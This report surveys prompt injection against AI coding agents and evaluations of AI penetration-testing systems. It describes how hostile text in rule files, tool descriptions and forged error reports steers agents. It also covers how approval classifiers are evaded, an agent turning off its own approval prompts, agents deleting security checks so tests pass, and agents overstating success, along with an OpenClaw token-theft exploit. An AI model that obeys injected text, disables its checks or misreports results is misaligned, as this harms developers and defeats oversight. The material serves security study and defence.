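# Automated penetration testing and the security flaws of AI coding tools

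## Coding agents, penetration tests and what can go wrong

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its flaws before an attacker does. Specialists have run these tests for decades, by hand and with software tools. Companies and researchers now also build AI pentesters, which are systems of one or more language-model agents that carry out all or part of a test. These systems examine AI coding tools, among other products.

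A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services to finish a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. An AI editor is a code editor with a coding agent built in, such as Cursor or Microsoft's Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot.

Coding agents interest security testers because they usually run on a developer's own machine with the developer's access rights, next to passwords, cloud credentials and unpublished source code. Much of the text they read also comes from people the developer has never met. If one of those people can steer the agent, they may be able to run commands of their choice on the developer's machine, which is known as remote code execution.

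### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code walks through almost exactly this example. The model receives the developer's request together with standing instructions and a description of each tool it may use. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run anything itself. Instead, it writes a structured request, for instance to run the project's test suite. The software around the model checks whether the action is allowed and, if so, runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model receives next.

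In Anthropic's example, the test output shows three failures. On the second turn, the model requests the source file and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, it replies with a plain sentence and no tool request, which ends the loop. When the permission check refuses an action, the model receives the refusal as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

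The developer's request, the standing instructions, the file contents and the command output accumulate in a single text, the context window, and the model's next proposal depends on all of it. An outsider who gets text into any part of the context window can therefore influence the next command.

Some of that text arrives before the first turn. Claude Code loads a file of project instructions at the start of every session (Anthropic, *How Claude Code works*), and other tools have similar rule files. These files are stored in the repository (the folder of code and history that developers copy from one another), so a developer who copies a stranger's repository also copies the stranger's rules. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this route in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They put 314 different hostile instructions into rule files, gave Cursor and GitHub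 Copilot ordinary tasks in five real codebases, and recorded which commands ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The tests used product versions and models from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's tools, but rule files still load in the same way.

The agent also takes in outside text as it reads. Source comments, documentation and even file names can contain instructions, and so can skills, which are files that developers download to teach an agent a particular job. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 published skills in which the security company Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4%.

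Running a project's tests also exposes the machine, because a test suite is a program, and so is the installation script of any package the project depends on. An attacker who wrote either one can run code as soon as the agent runs it, without having to mislead the model. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a demonstration in which Cursor's agent, while reviewing a proposed change, installed a harmful package that the change had added. Cursor's standing instructions at the time encouraged the agent to read issues (bug reports) and pull requests (proposed changes), both of which outsiders can usually submit to a public project.

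If the failure is obscure, the agent may search the web, and any page it opens is added to its context. It may also read error reports from a monitoring service. Such a service has to accept reports from ordinary visitors' browsers, so it also accepts forged ones. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how researchers at Tenet Security used forged reports to make popular coding agents run commands. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, reports a success rate of 85%.

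Those reports reached the agents through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol lets one agent work with many services without custom code for each. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists what a server can offer: resources, which are read-only data such as files or database records; prompts, which are reusable instruction templates; and tools, which are functions that the agent can call. Each tool comes with a description of its purpose and inputs, which the model also reads. An attacker can plant hostile instructions in the data that a legitimate server passes on, or publish a server whose tool descriptions contain them.

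### Why a model follows text it should only read

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The name dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the fixed structure of the query separately from the visitor's input, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

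David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such cure exists for language models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's request and a sentence from a stranger's bug report arrive in the same sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks which is an instruction and which is data. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions or wrap outside text in markers. Both methods help, but they only make the model more likely to treat the text correctly, whereas a database engine enforces the separation.

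David C prefers the comparison to a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. He calls the language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

How much does the tendency help? Filters that look for injected instructions have done badly against determined opponents. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce results for six of them. Earlier reports had put the share of attacks that got through at under 12% in every case, and when researchers adapted their attacks to each filter, between 78% and 93% got through. (Maloyan and Namiot compiled these numbers and did not rerun the experiments.)

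The models themselves have improved a great deal. In results Anthropic published in September 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time on a fixed collection of attacks. An adaptive attacker, which the testing company Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the scenarios. Additional probes that inspect incoming text cut this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The adaptive attacker had 200 tries per scenario, and few real attackers could practise so freely. However, someone who plants the same text in front of thousands of agents can still compromise some of them with a low success rate.

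### What each safeguard is meant to stop

A trust boundary is the point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Because the model has no dependable trust boundary inside it, the makers of coding agents build boundaries into the surrounding software. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval from sandboxing. Approval determines whether an action can run without a person's confirmation. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the action can reach once it runs.

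Approval prompts are meant to let a person block a harmful action before it happens, which works only if the person reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study that a research vendor ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, but the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue.

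Anthropic addresses this by having a second model, a classifier, review actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures are Anthropic's own, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays a less favorable outside result. The researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past the classifier about 80% of the time.

An allowlist names commands that may run without a prompt, and is meant to spare people trivial prompts so that they attend to the serious ones. But the text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. A developer who pre-approves the Python interpreter has pre-approved any program written in Python. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026; 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice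 permit nearly as much.

Workspace trust deals with an older danger that has nothing to do with language models. Editors run many things automatically when someone opens a project, and a project can contain build tasks or settings that point to a harmful program. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that Visual Studio Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which disables agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some project settings and many extensions until the developer marks the folder as trusted. This is awkward for developers who want an agent's help in understanding an unfamiliar project, because they have to trust the project before the agent can run.

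Sandboxes are meant to limit the damage when all other defenses fail. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, as of mid-2026, Codex's default settings let commands write only inside the project folder and temporary directories, blocked network access, and prevented changes to certain sensitive folders within the project. A hijacked agent under those limits can still damage the project but will struggle to send data out.

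However, defaults differ between products. Microsoft notes that turning on its sandbox does not by itself block outgoing network traffic, and that the editor's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox. The project folder is another gap, because the agent must be able to change it to be useful. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in its sandbox can rewrite the folder's build files and editor settings, and that by default these changes appear immediately on the developer's real machine. Programs outside the sandbox may later run what those files specify.

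### Four kinds of flaw

Some flaws in AI coding tools are ordinary programming bugs, which a programmer can fix completely by correcting the faulty code. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that in Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) skipped the allowlist check, even when the allowlist was empty.

The tendency to follow instructions planted in text comes from the model itself. The model can propose what the person who planted them wanted even when the permission check, file reader and command runner all work as designed. A vendor can make this rarer and limit its consequences but cannot remove it with a patch, so a tester has to measure how often it happens.

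Features that are acceptable alone can be unsafe in combination, a problem known as feature interaction. For example, GitHub Copilot could once edit files in a project without asking, and one of those files held the setting that turned off approval prompts. Planted text could therefore lead the agent to turn off its own approval prompts. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring explicit action from the user before automatic approval takes effect.

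Flaws in the code an agent writes cause harm later, to people other than the developer. For example, a developer may ask an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent may do it by deleting a security check. The agent has followed the instruction and nobody has attacked the developer's machine, but the finished program ships with the weakness. Microsoft advises against treating an agent's report of success as proof that the work meets its requirements.

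A real attack can span more than one of these categories. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, even after the agent lost direct access to the terminal, planted text could still get it to write harmful calls into source files that the developer would run later. The categories still help a tester decide where to look and what would count as a repair. For example, reading the tool's source code may expose a faulty allowlist check, but it will not show how often the model follows instructions in a forged bug report.

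### How a penetration test proceeds

In a conventional penetration test, the system's owner and the testers first agree in writing on the scope, including which systems, versions and accounts the testers may attack, which methods are off limits, and whom to call if something breaks. The agreement also gives the testers authorization for work that would otherwise be a crime.

During the reconnaissance that follows, the testers list everything that accepts input or holds privileges. For a coding agent, that includes the files it loads automatically, the services it connects to, the actions it takes without a prompt and the accounts whose privileges it uses. Testers study the running product from outside in black-box testing, and have its source code in white-box testing.

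From this they form a hypothesis. A good one is specific, such as that when a developer opens a repository containing a certain kind of file, a command will run that no one approved. In the exploitation stage, they try to make this happen in a safe setting, with a harmless effect such as creating an empty file. Success demonstrates the flaw, and failure usually suggests the next hypothesis, so testers repeat these stages many times. They then report the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw, its consequences and a proposed fix. After the owner fixes the flaw, the testers retry the original attack along with close variants, since programmers often block only the exact example in the report. AI pentesters work through much the same stages, often with a validator, a separate check that a reported flaw can be exploited.

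A vulnerability scanner only compares a system with a catalogue of known problems, such as outdated components and common misconfigurations. It is practical to run every night, but it produces many false positives (reported flaws that are not flaws) and misses problems that nobody has described. A scanner could inspect each feature in the Copilot example and report nothing.

A code audit is a systematic reading of the source code. It can cover rarely used code that an outside tester would never trigger. But an auditor may report a weakness that no attacker can reach in practice, and may miss one that depends on how customers configure the product or how the model responds.

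A penetration test gives strong evidence about the attacks the testers tried but little about any others. Coding agents make this limitation worse because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. A planted instruction that fails once may succeed on the twentieth attempt, so testers need repeated trials before they can rule out an attack.

### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

When a flaw in a product becomes public, it usually receives a CVE number so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999. Each number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-22708, the Cursor allowlist bug. It does not indicate how serious the flaw is, and a product without CVE numbers may still have flaws. Many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products.

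The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) separately rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it damages the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, still widely used alongside the newer version 4.0, a formula converts the answers into impact and exploitability scores, adds them and rounds up to one decimal place.

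A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of the affected system has an impact part of 5.87. If the attack is easy, works over a network and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim, the exploitability part is 3.89 and the score is 9.8. If the victim has to do something first, exploitability falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. If the attack also counts as local, as it does when the victim opens a malicious file on their own machine, the score is 7.8.

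These answers can be hard to settle for coding agents. A developer who asks an agent to fix a test has not knowingly opened anything, so two careful scorers may disagree about whether the request counts as an action by the victim. Each score also covers only one flaw, so it does not reflect cases where two medium-severity flaws together give an attacker full control of a machine.

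## How AI pentesters search, and how they compare with professionals

The designers of an AI pentester have to decide in advance how it divides the work, what it remembers and when it stops. ARTEMIS is a useful example because its code is public and its makers tested it against human professionals on a real network. Researchers at Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI built it in 2025. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the test.

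### From the first scan to the report

The system first maps the target by finding out which machines respond, which programs they run, and in which versions. This step needs little intelligence. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that splits a penetration test into six stages, uses a fixed set of ordinary scanning tools for the mapping and tests language models only on the other five stages.

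Next, a model forms hypotheses by looking up known weaknesses in the programs it has found and adding general ones, such as default passwords. It then discards those whose conditions do not hold, such as a Windows-only flaw when the machine runs Linux.

In ARTEMIS, a supervisor agent works from a long to-do list and hands tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a modified copy of OpenAI's Codex. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions for its task, with hints about suitable tools and the limits of the test. In the trial, up to eight sub-agents worked at the same time, with an average of just under three.

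A sub-agent runs commands and reads the responses in a loop, as a coding agent does when fixing a test. If an attempt fails with an error, the sub-agent corrects it and tries again. If an attempt yields a password, the supervisor can add new tasks to the list. Once the supervisor judges that it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the context window and starts a new session, so it can continue for many hours.

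A triage module validates each claimed flaw before it reaches a person. It checks that the flaw is plausible, in scope and not a repeat, then tries to reproduce it. If either step fails, the module returns the reason to the supervisor. If both succeed, it assigns a severity and writes the report.

The agent has to read the target's responses correctly throughout the process, because it uses them both to choose its next action and as evidence. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing a relay between five AI models and a deliberately vulnerable web shop. In half of 450 runs, the relay altered selected responses after the shop had processed the request.

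In one version, an attack on the login page worked, but the agent saw a message that the password was wrong. A differently encoded request would still have revealed the flaw. None of the five models recovered a supported finding, although they took a median of 14 extra actions, many of them repetitions. A long log is therefore poor evidence that an agent has tested something thoroughly. In another version, the relay removed one piece of evidence from a single login, and a second login would show it again. Of the 45 runs with altered responses that obtained this evidence, 44 went on to produce a supported report.

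### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues recruited ten security professionals and paid each a flat $2,000. The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (sections of the network). The researchers gave everyone a student-level account and asked for at least ten hours of work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten.

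The researchers scored each valid finding by adding its technical complexity to a weight for its severity. The weight was 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for merely informational. Complexity was the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them all:

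- exploited: detection + exploitation + severity weight
- only confirmed: detection − 0.2 × exploitation + severity weight

A default administrator password on a server controller earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. An outdated WordPress plugin that a tester confirmed but did not exploit earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4 points. Oddly, the harder a flaw is to exploit, the more points the formula deducts for only confirming it.

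| Tester | Place of 15 | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
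| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second made nine valid findings. Its supervisor rotated among Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, o3, o3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its sub-agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Its high placing does not depend on the unusual scoring formula, since it would have come third by number of valid findings and still second by severity alone.

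The researchers also entered six existing agents. Two were versions of CyAgent, a research system, running different models, and a third was Codex. The other three found nothing because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA, but they did not refuse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how ARTEMIS divides and words its tasks, which means that a model's refusals are a weak safeguard against someone who builds a similar system.

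The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour in model fees, about the same as the $60 an hour for a professional. The study's summary compares that $60 with $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and had only 55% of its submissions accepted. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched every agent session or the university IT employee who monitored the network.

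ARTEMIS differed from the professionals more clearly in its false positives than in its scores. The ten people made 71 submissions in total, and reviewers rejected one as invalid and another as a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22 in total, and reviewers rejected seven. In one case, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had answered "200 OK", the web's standard code for success. The server had rejected the password, and the code meant only that it had successfully sent the login page again. A person looking at a browser would have seen immediately that the login had failed.

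ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could take control of certain Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS reached the same TinyPilot page, searched the web for flaws in that version, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But using text commands also led it to one finding that every professional missed. Modern browsers refused to open an old server's page because its encryption was so outdated. The professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

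The contest had few participants and was shorter than most commercial tests, which last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so a real attacker, human or AI, would have had a harder time.

### Recognising a weakness and exploiting it

Afterwards, Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints at five levels of detail. It found each flaw at least once. It made only one attempt at each level, so the evidence is rough, but it suggests that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks and had missed the flaws because it didn't recognise the opportunities to attack.

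*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar gap for five open-source AI pentesters on 70 vulnerable web targets. The systems succeeded in up to 90% of cases when given accurate information about a flaw, but they generally found about half of the flaws on their own.

In PentestEval, Yang and colleagues compared nine models' answers with those of human experts on 346 tasks in 12 vulnerable environments, using scales from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.55 at discarding weaknesses that did not apply and about 0.6 at repairing faulty attack scripts. They averaged only 0.29 at gathering possible weaknesses, 0.26 at writing an attack that worked and 0.25 at choosing what to attack next. Ranking the weaknesses by CVSS score, without a model, did about as well at that last step.

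Some errors were basic. Models judged that version 5.0.20 of a program fell outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but not when it was written in words. Other errors were failures of planning. Models rated each weakness separately and overlooked that one attack had to come before another, such as gaining access to an account before using a function restricted to account holders.

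The best fully automatic systems in PentestEval completed 31% of their runs. When Yang and colleagues gave a simple step-by-step pipeline the experts' choice of attacks, its success rate rose from 31% to 67%. A journal accepted the paper in October 2026, but the scores are far out of date because the models range from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 and the complete runs used GPT-4o.

Planning problems have lasted longer. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs and attributed 58% of them to planning and memory. Agents forgot passwords they had found earlier, committed to one path too soon, or kept exploring without ever attacking. Better tools did not help with these failures. The researchers then built PentestGPT v2, which estimates how hard each path will be and abandons unpromising ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, it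 solved up to 91% of 104 web exercises. It also took over four of the five machines in a simulated company network, compared with at most two for earlier systems.

### Does the surrounding software matter?

Deng and colleagues also found that differences between designs shrink as models improve. Five existing systems solved 27% to 39% of the web exercises with GPT-4o, and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source AI pentesters with two ordinary coding agents given only brief instructions. The coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 points, more than most of the specialised systems. Six of the specialised systems had a built-in library of attack knowledge. Three of these improved markedly when the researchers removed the library, mainly because it had suggested attacks that did not fit the target.

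The ARTEMIS results seem to show the opposite. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 on the university network, while Codex scored 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4 with the same GPT-5 model. The size of the task probably explains the gap. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, which may be enough for one small exercise but not for 8,000 machines. On Cybench, a set of short exercises, ARTEMIS did not beat CyAgent by more than chance would explain. Software that divides the work and keeps notes seems to help mainly on large tasks.

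Most of these exercises follow the capture-the-flag format, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that such exercises tend to overstate real-world ability. Every exercise has a solution, whereas a real product may have no exploitable flaw. A pass or fail mark also doesn't show whether the solver reasoned well or adapted to the exercise.

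AI can still find flaws in real software that other tools miss. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in 2026 an AI agent found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the flaw more than five million times without detecting it.

### What practitioners do with these tools

Yu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience for *Beyond Automation* (November 2026). About 95% had used language-model tools for penetration testing in the previous year, most often general coding agents such as Claude Code. Three quarters of the users said they checked the output substantially before acting on it. Even if AI could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep people involved, mainly to control risk. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all in mainland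 China, and more than a third did not work in security roles.

The same researchers ran a trial with 40 testers in 20 pairs matched by experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. After eight hours on identical test networks, the assisted testers averaged 15.3 accepted findings and the unassisted testers averaged 5.6, although an unassisted tester had the highest individual score. Assisted testers also went outside the agreed scope far more often.

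The researchers also ran the same AI on the network once without a human tester. It produced 22 accepted findings, more than the average assisted tester, but never got beyond the outward-facing part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers did, compared with three of the unassisted testers. Several of the assisted testers got further because they decided to leave a target where the AI was stuck, or to keep going after it had reported that there was nothing left to try.

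The additional findings also took more work to check. Reviewers examined 411 candidate findings from the assisted group and 139 from the unassisted group. They rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's candidates, some as unsupported and some as duplicates. The study's totals imply a rejection rate of about 19% for the unassisted group, so AI made the average candidate only a little less reliable. But the number of rejected candidates rose from about 27 to about 105.

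### Why rare flaws produce so many false positives

Peng and colleagues saw eight of their 13 systems submit invented flags, for example by mistaking encoded text for the real flag. In an exercise, the scoring program rejects an invented flag immediately. With a real product, there is no known answer to check against, so invented findings go into the report, and even a fairly accurate detector can fill it with them.

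Consider a product with 1,000 places where a flaw might be, of which 10 really contain one. A detector examines them all. It catches nine of the 10 real flaws and wrongly flags about 5% of the 990 harmless places, or about 50. The developer receives 59 reports:

true reports ÷ all reports = 9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

The detector correctly classifies roughly 95% of the places it examines, yet about 85% of its reports are wrong. Harmless places outnumber real flaws by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real finds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reducing false alarms can raise the share of true reports more than catching extra flaws does. Catching all 10 flaws would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false alarms from 50 to five would raise it to 64%.

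In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt made the same point using the example of a medical test. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, a company that develops AI pentesters.

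Letting the agent run commands to confirm its suspicions does not solve the problem, because it can also misread the results. One agent in the talk believed it had read the password file on a target server, but because of a mistake in its command, it had read the one on its own machine.

### Checking with planted strings

XBOW's solution was to have a few lines of ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether an attack succeeded. Before the test, its software places a long random string somewhere an outsider should not be able to reach, such as a file on the server, a database or an internal web page. The agent attacks the system and submits any string it finds, and the code compares this with the planted one. The string is too long to guess, so a match shows that the agent reached the protected place, even if it explains the attack badly.

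In the invented example, suppose the agent tries to prove all 59 suspicions. It retrieves the string through eight of the nine real flaws, and through one of the 50 false ones because of a mistake in the setup. Eight of its nine reports are now true, or 89% instead of 15%. However, the developer never hears about the one real flaw that the agent could not exploit.

XBOW can plant a string only in a target it has access to. For other targets, its software requires the agent to supply evidence that a program can test. If the agent reports that it can pass commands to a database, it has to supply one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both requests and times the responses itself.

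Such checks are easier to cheat. One validator opened a web address in a browser and looked for signs that the website had run an attacker's script. The programmers had forgotten to check the type of address, so the agent submitted one that contained its own script, which would run even if the website had no flaw. Making a validator stricter reduces false positives but causes it to miss more real flaws. For example, as proof that an attacker can read any file, a lenient validator might accept a single copied system file, while a strict one might require a program that can fetch any file on request.

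XBOW used these methods to test publicly available software packages on a large scale. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 flaws, 22 of which had CVE numbers, and had about 650 more issues waiting.

A planted string shows that secret information got out, but only from places where someone planted one. It cannot show whether the access was a flaw. Some home storage programs, for example, let users read any file on the device by design. It also cannot detect an attacker who changes or deletes data, makes a service unavailable, or abuses a business rule, such as by applying a discount twice.

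These limits matter a great deal for coding agents, which read files and run commands in normal use. If a tester's planted text makes an agent fetch a secret string, the string proves that the agent read the file. Someone still has to judge whether this is a flaw, based on what the developer asked for and approved.

### The unknown total

A developer who uses an AI pentester would want to know what share of the product's flaws it finds. Nobody can calculate that share for a real product, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

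Researchers usually use a list of known flaws in place of the full set, which can overstate both the share of flaws an agent finds and the number of false claims it makes. Suppose the list for a test system has 10 entries and an agent reports 10 flaws, eight of them on the list. The agent appears to have found 80% of the flaws and made two false claims. But if the system actually contains 40 flaws and the two extra reports are correct, the agent has found 25% of the flaws and made no false claims.

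Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, propose in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) that the list of known flaws never be treated as complete. Experts periodically review the reports that match no entry and add the real flaws to the list. A program then scores all the agents again. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the list still contains only flaws that somebody has found.

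The human trials suggest that a single test can miss many flaws. The ten professionals in the ARTEMIS study found 49 distinct flaws. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people, so an eleventh person would probably have found more. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the 20 unassisted testers reported 16 flaws that no assisted tester did, 11 of them high or critical. The single autonomous run found eight flaws that all 40 people had missed.

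Repeated runs of one AI pentester also differ, and Conde and colleagues recommend pooling the results of those runs as well as averaging them. An agent that does moderately well on each run may find many flaws in total if it takes a different path each time. Pooling still does not reveal flaws that every run misses.

Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a different task. They choose a branch in real software, which is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point, and ask an agent for an input that makes the program take it. An earlier automated test has already found such an input, so a correct answer exists. The best of 15 combinations of model and software succeeded in 55% of cases. Finding a flaw requires reaching the code that contains it, but that is only part of the task.

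### Model judges and vendors' successes

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. In the system that Conde and colleagues released, a model compares each report with the list of known flaws, and a matching procedure ensures that an agent gets credit for each flaw only once. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for security testers, calls this much better than counting flags but notes as a weakness that the agent's report goes straight into the judging model's prompt.

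That makes prompt injection possible, because a sentence in the report can influence the verdict. The agent can include such a sentence by accident if it copies hostile text from the system it is testing.

An honest report can mislead a judge too. The judge sees only the agent's account of the test, and a mistaken agent may write with complete confidence. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, one AI-written report described a suspected weakness in a password reset function as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine. A reviewer can catch such errors only by checking the recorded commands and responses or by repeating the attack.

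Vendor announcements pose a different problem because they cover only selected results. A company that found flaws in 10 of the 20 products it tested can publish as many articles as one that found flaws in 10 of 2,000. Tests that find nothing interest few readers, and customers usually keep their results confidential. XBOW's 174 reported flaws show that its method works on real software, but not how many flaws it missed in the same packages. The same applies to the flaw in OpenClaw that Hackian and depthfirst each found, and to the one that Wiz's Red Agent found at Snowflake. To estimate a failure rate, an outsider would need to know how many products the vendor tested, how many runs it made on each, how many reports the reviewers rejected, and which flaws other testers later found in the same products.

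## OpenClaw: one flaw found by two AI tools

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run commands and change files like any coding agent, but people also give it their messages, calendars and account keys. In early 2026, AI systems from two security companies, Ethiack and depthfirst, separately found the same serious flaw in it, CVE-2026-25253. Ethiack's system attacked a running copy from outside (black-box testing), while depthfirst's worked from the source code (white-box testing), so the two methods can be compared on a single flaw.

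### How a link gives away the access token

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that stores settings, passes messages to the model and sends commands to connected devices. Users manage the gateway through a control page in their web browser. The page communicates with the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. The page logs in with an access token, a long random string that it keeps in the browser's storage.

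depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the flaw to three steps in the code:

1. The control page reads a server address from the link that opened it and saves this as the gateway's address.
2. It connects to the saved address as soon as it loads.
3. It sends the stored token as part of logging in.

depthfirst calls each step safe in isolation, and each has a sensible purpose. OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)*, a page of its documentation, describes developers who run the control page on one machine and the gateway on another. A link containing the gateway's address is a convenient way to connect the two. Connecting at once saves the user a click, and the gateway needs the token to know who is logging in.

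But the first step lets whoever wrote the link choose the server, while the third treats that server as the user's own gateway, and no code in between checks that it is. A stranger can write a link that opens the victim's control page and names the stranger's server as the gateway. When the victim clicks the link, the page connects to that server and sends it the token. A malicious website can also open the link automatically, so visiting the site is enough. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's own security advisory, the only precondition is that the victim has already logged in to the control page.

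The attacker needs the link because browsers keep each site's storage separate. A malicious site cannot read the control page's token, so the link makes the control page send it to the attacker.

If the victim's gateway accepts connections from the internet, the attacker can now log in and act as the victim. BeyondMachines, a security news site, cites a count of more than 40,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, about 15,200 of them vulnerable to remote code execution.

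### Reaching a gateway on the victim's own machine

Most people run OpenClaw so that only programs on the same computer can connect to the gateway. The token still leaks in that case, because the victim's browser makes the outgoing connection. However, the attacker cannot reach the gateway from outside to use the token.

The victim's browser can reach the gateway, and it also runs code from every website the victim visits. For ordinary web requests, browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which largely prevents a page from one site from interacting with another site. They do not apply this policy to WebSockets. The browser sends the server the name of the site that opened the connection (its origin), and the server must check it before accepting the connection. OpenClaw's gateway did not check the origin, so any website could connect to it through a visitor's browser.

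This second flaw was not enough on its own to take over a gateway either, because the gateway still required a token. The attack on a local installation needs both flaws. A malicious page opens the control page with the altered link, which sends the token to the attacker's server. The malicious page then connects to the gateway on the victim's machine and logs in with the stolen token. depthfirst says the whole sequence takes milliseconds.

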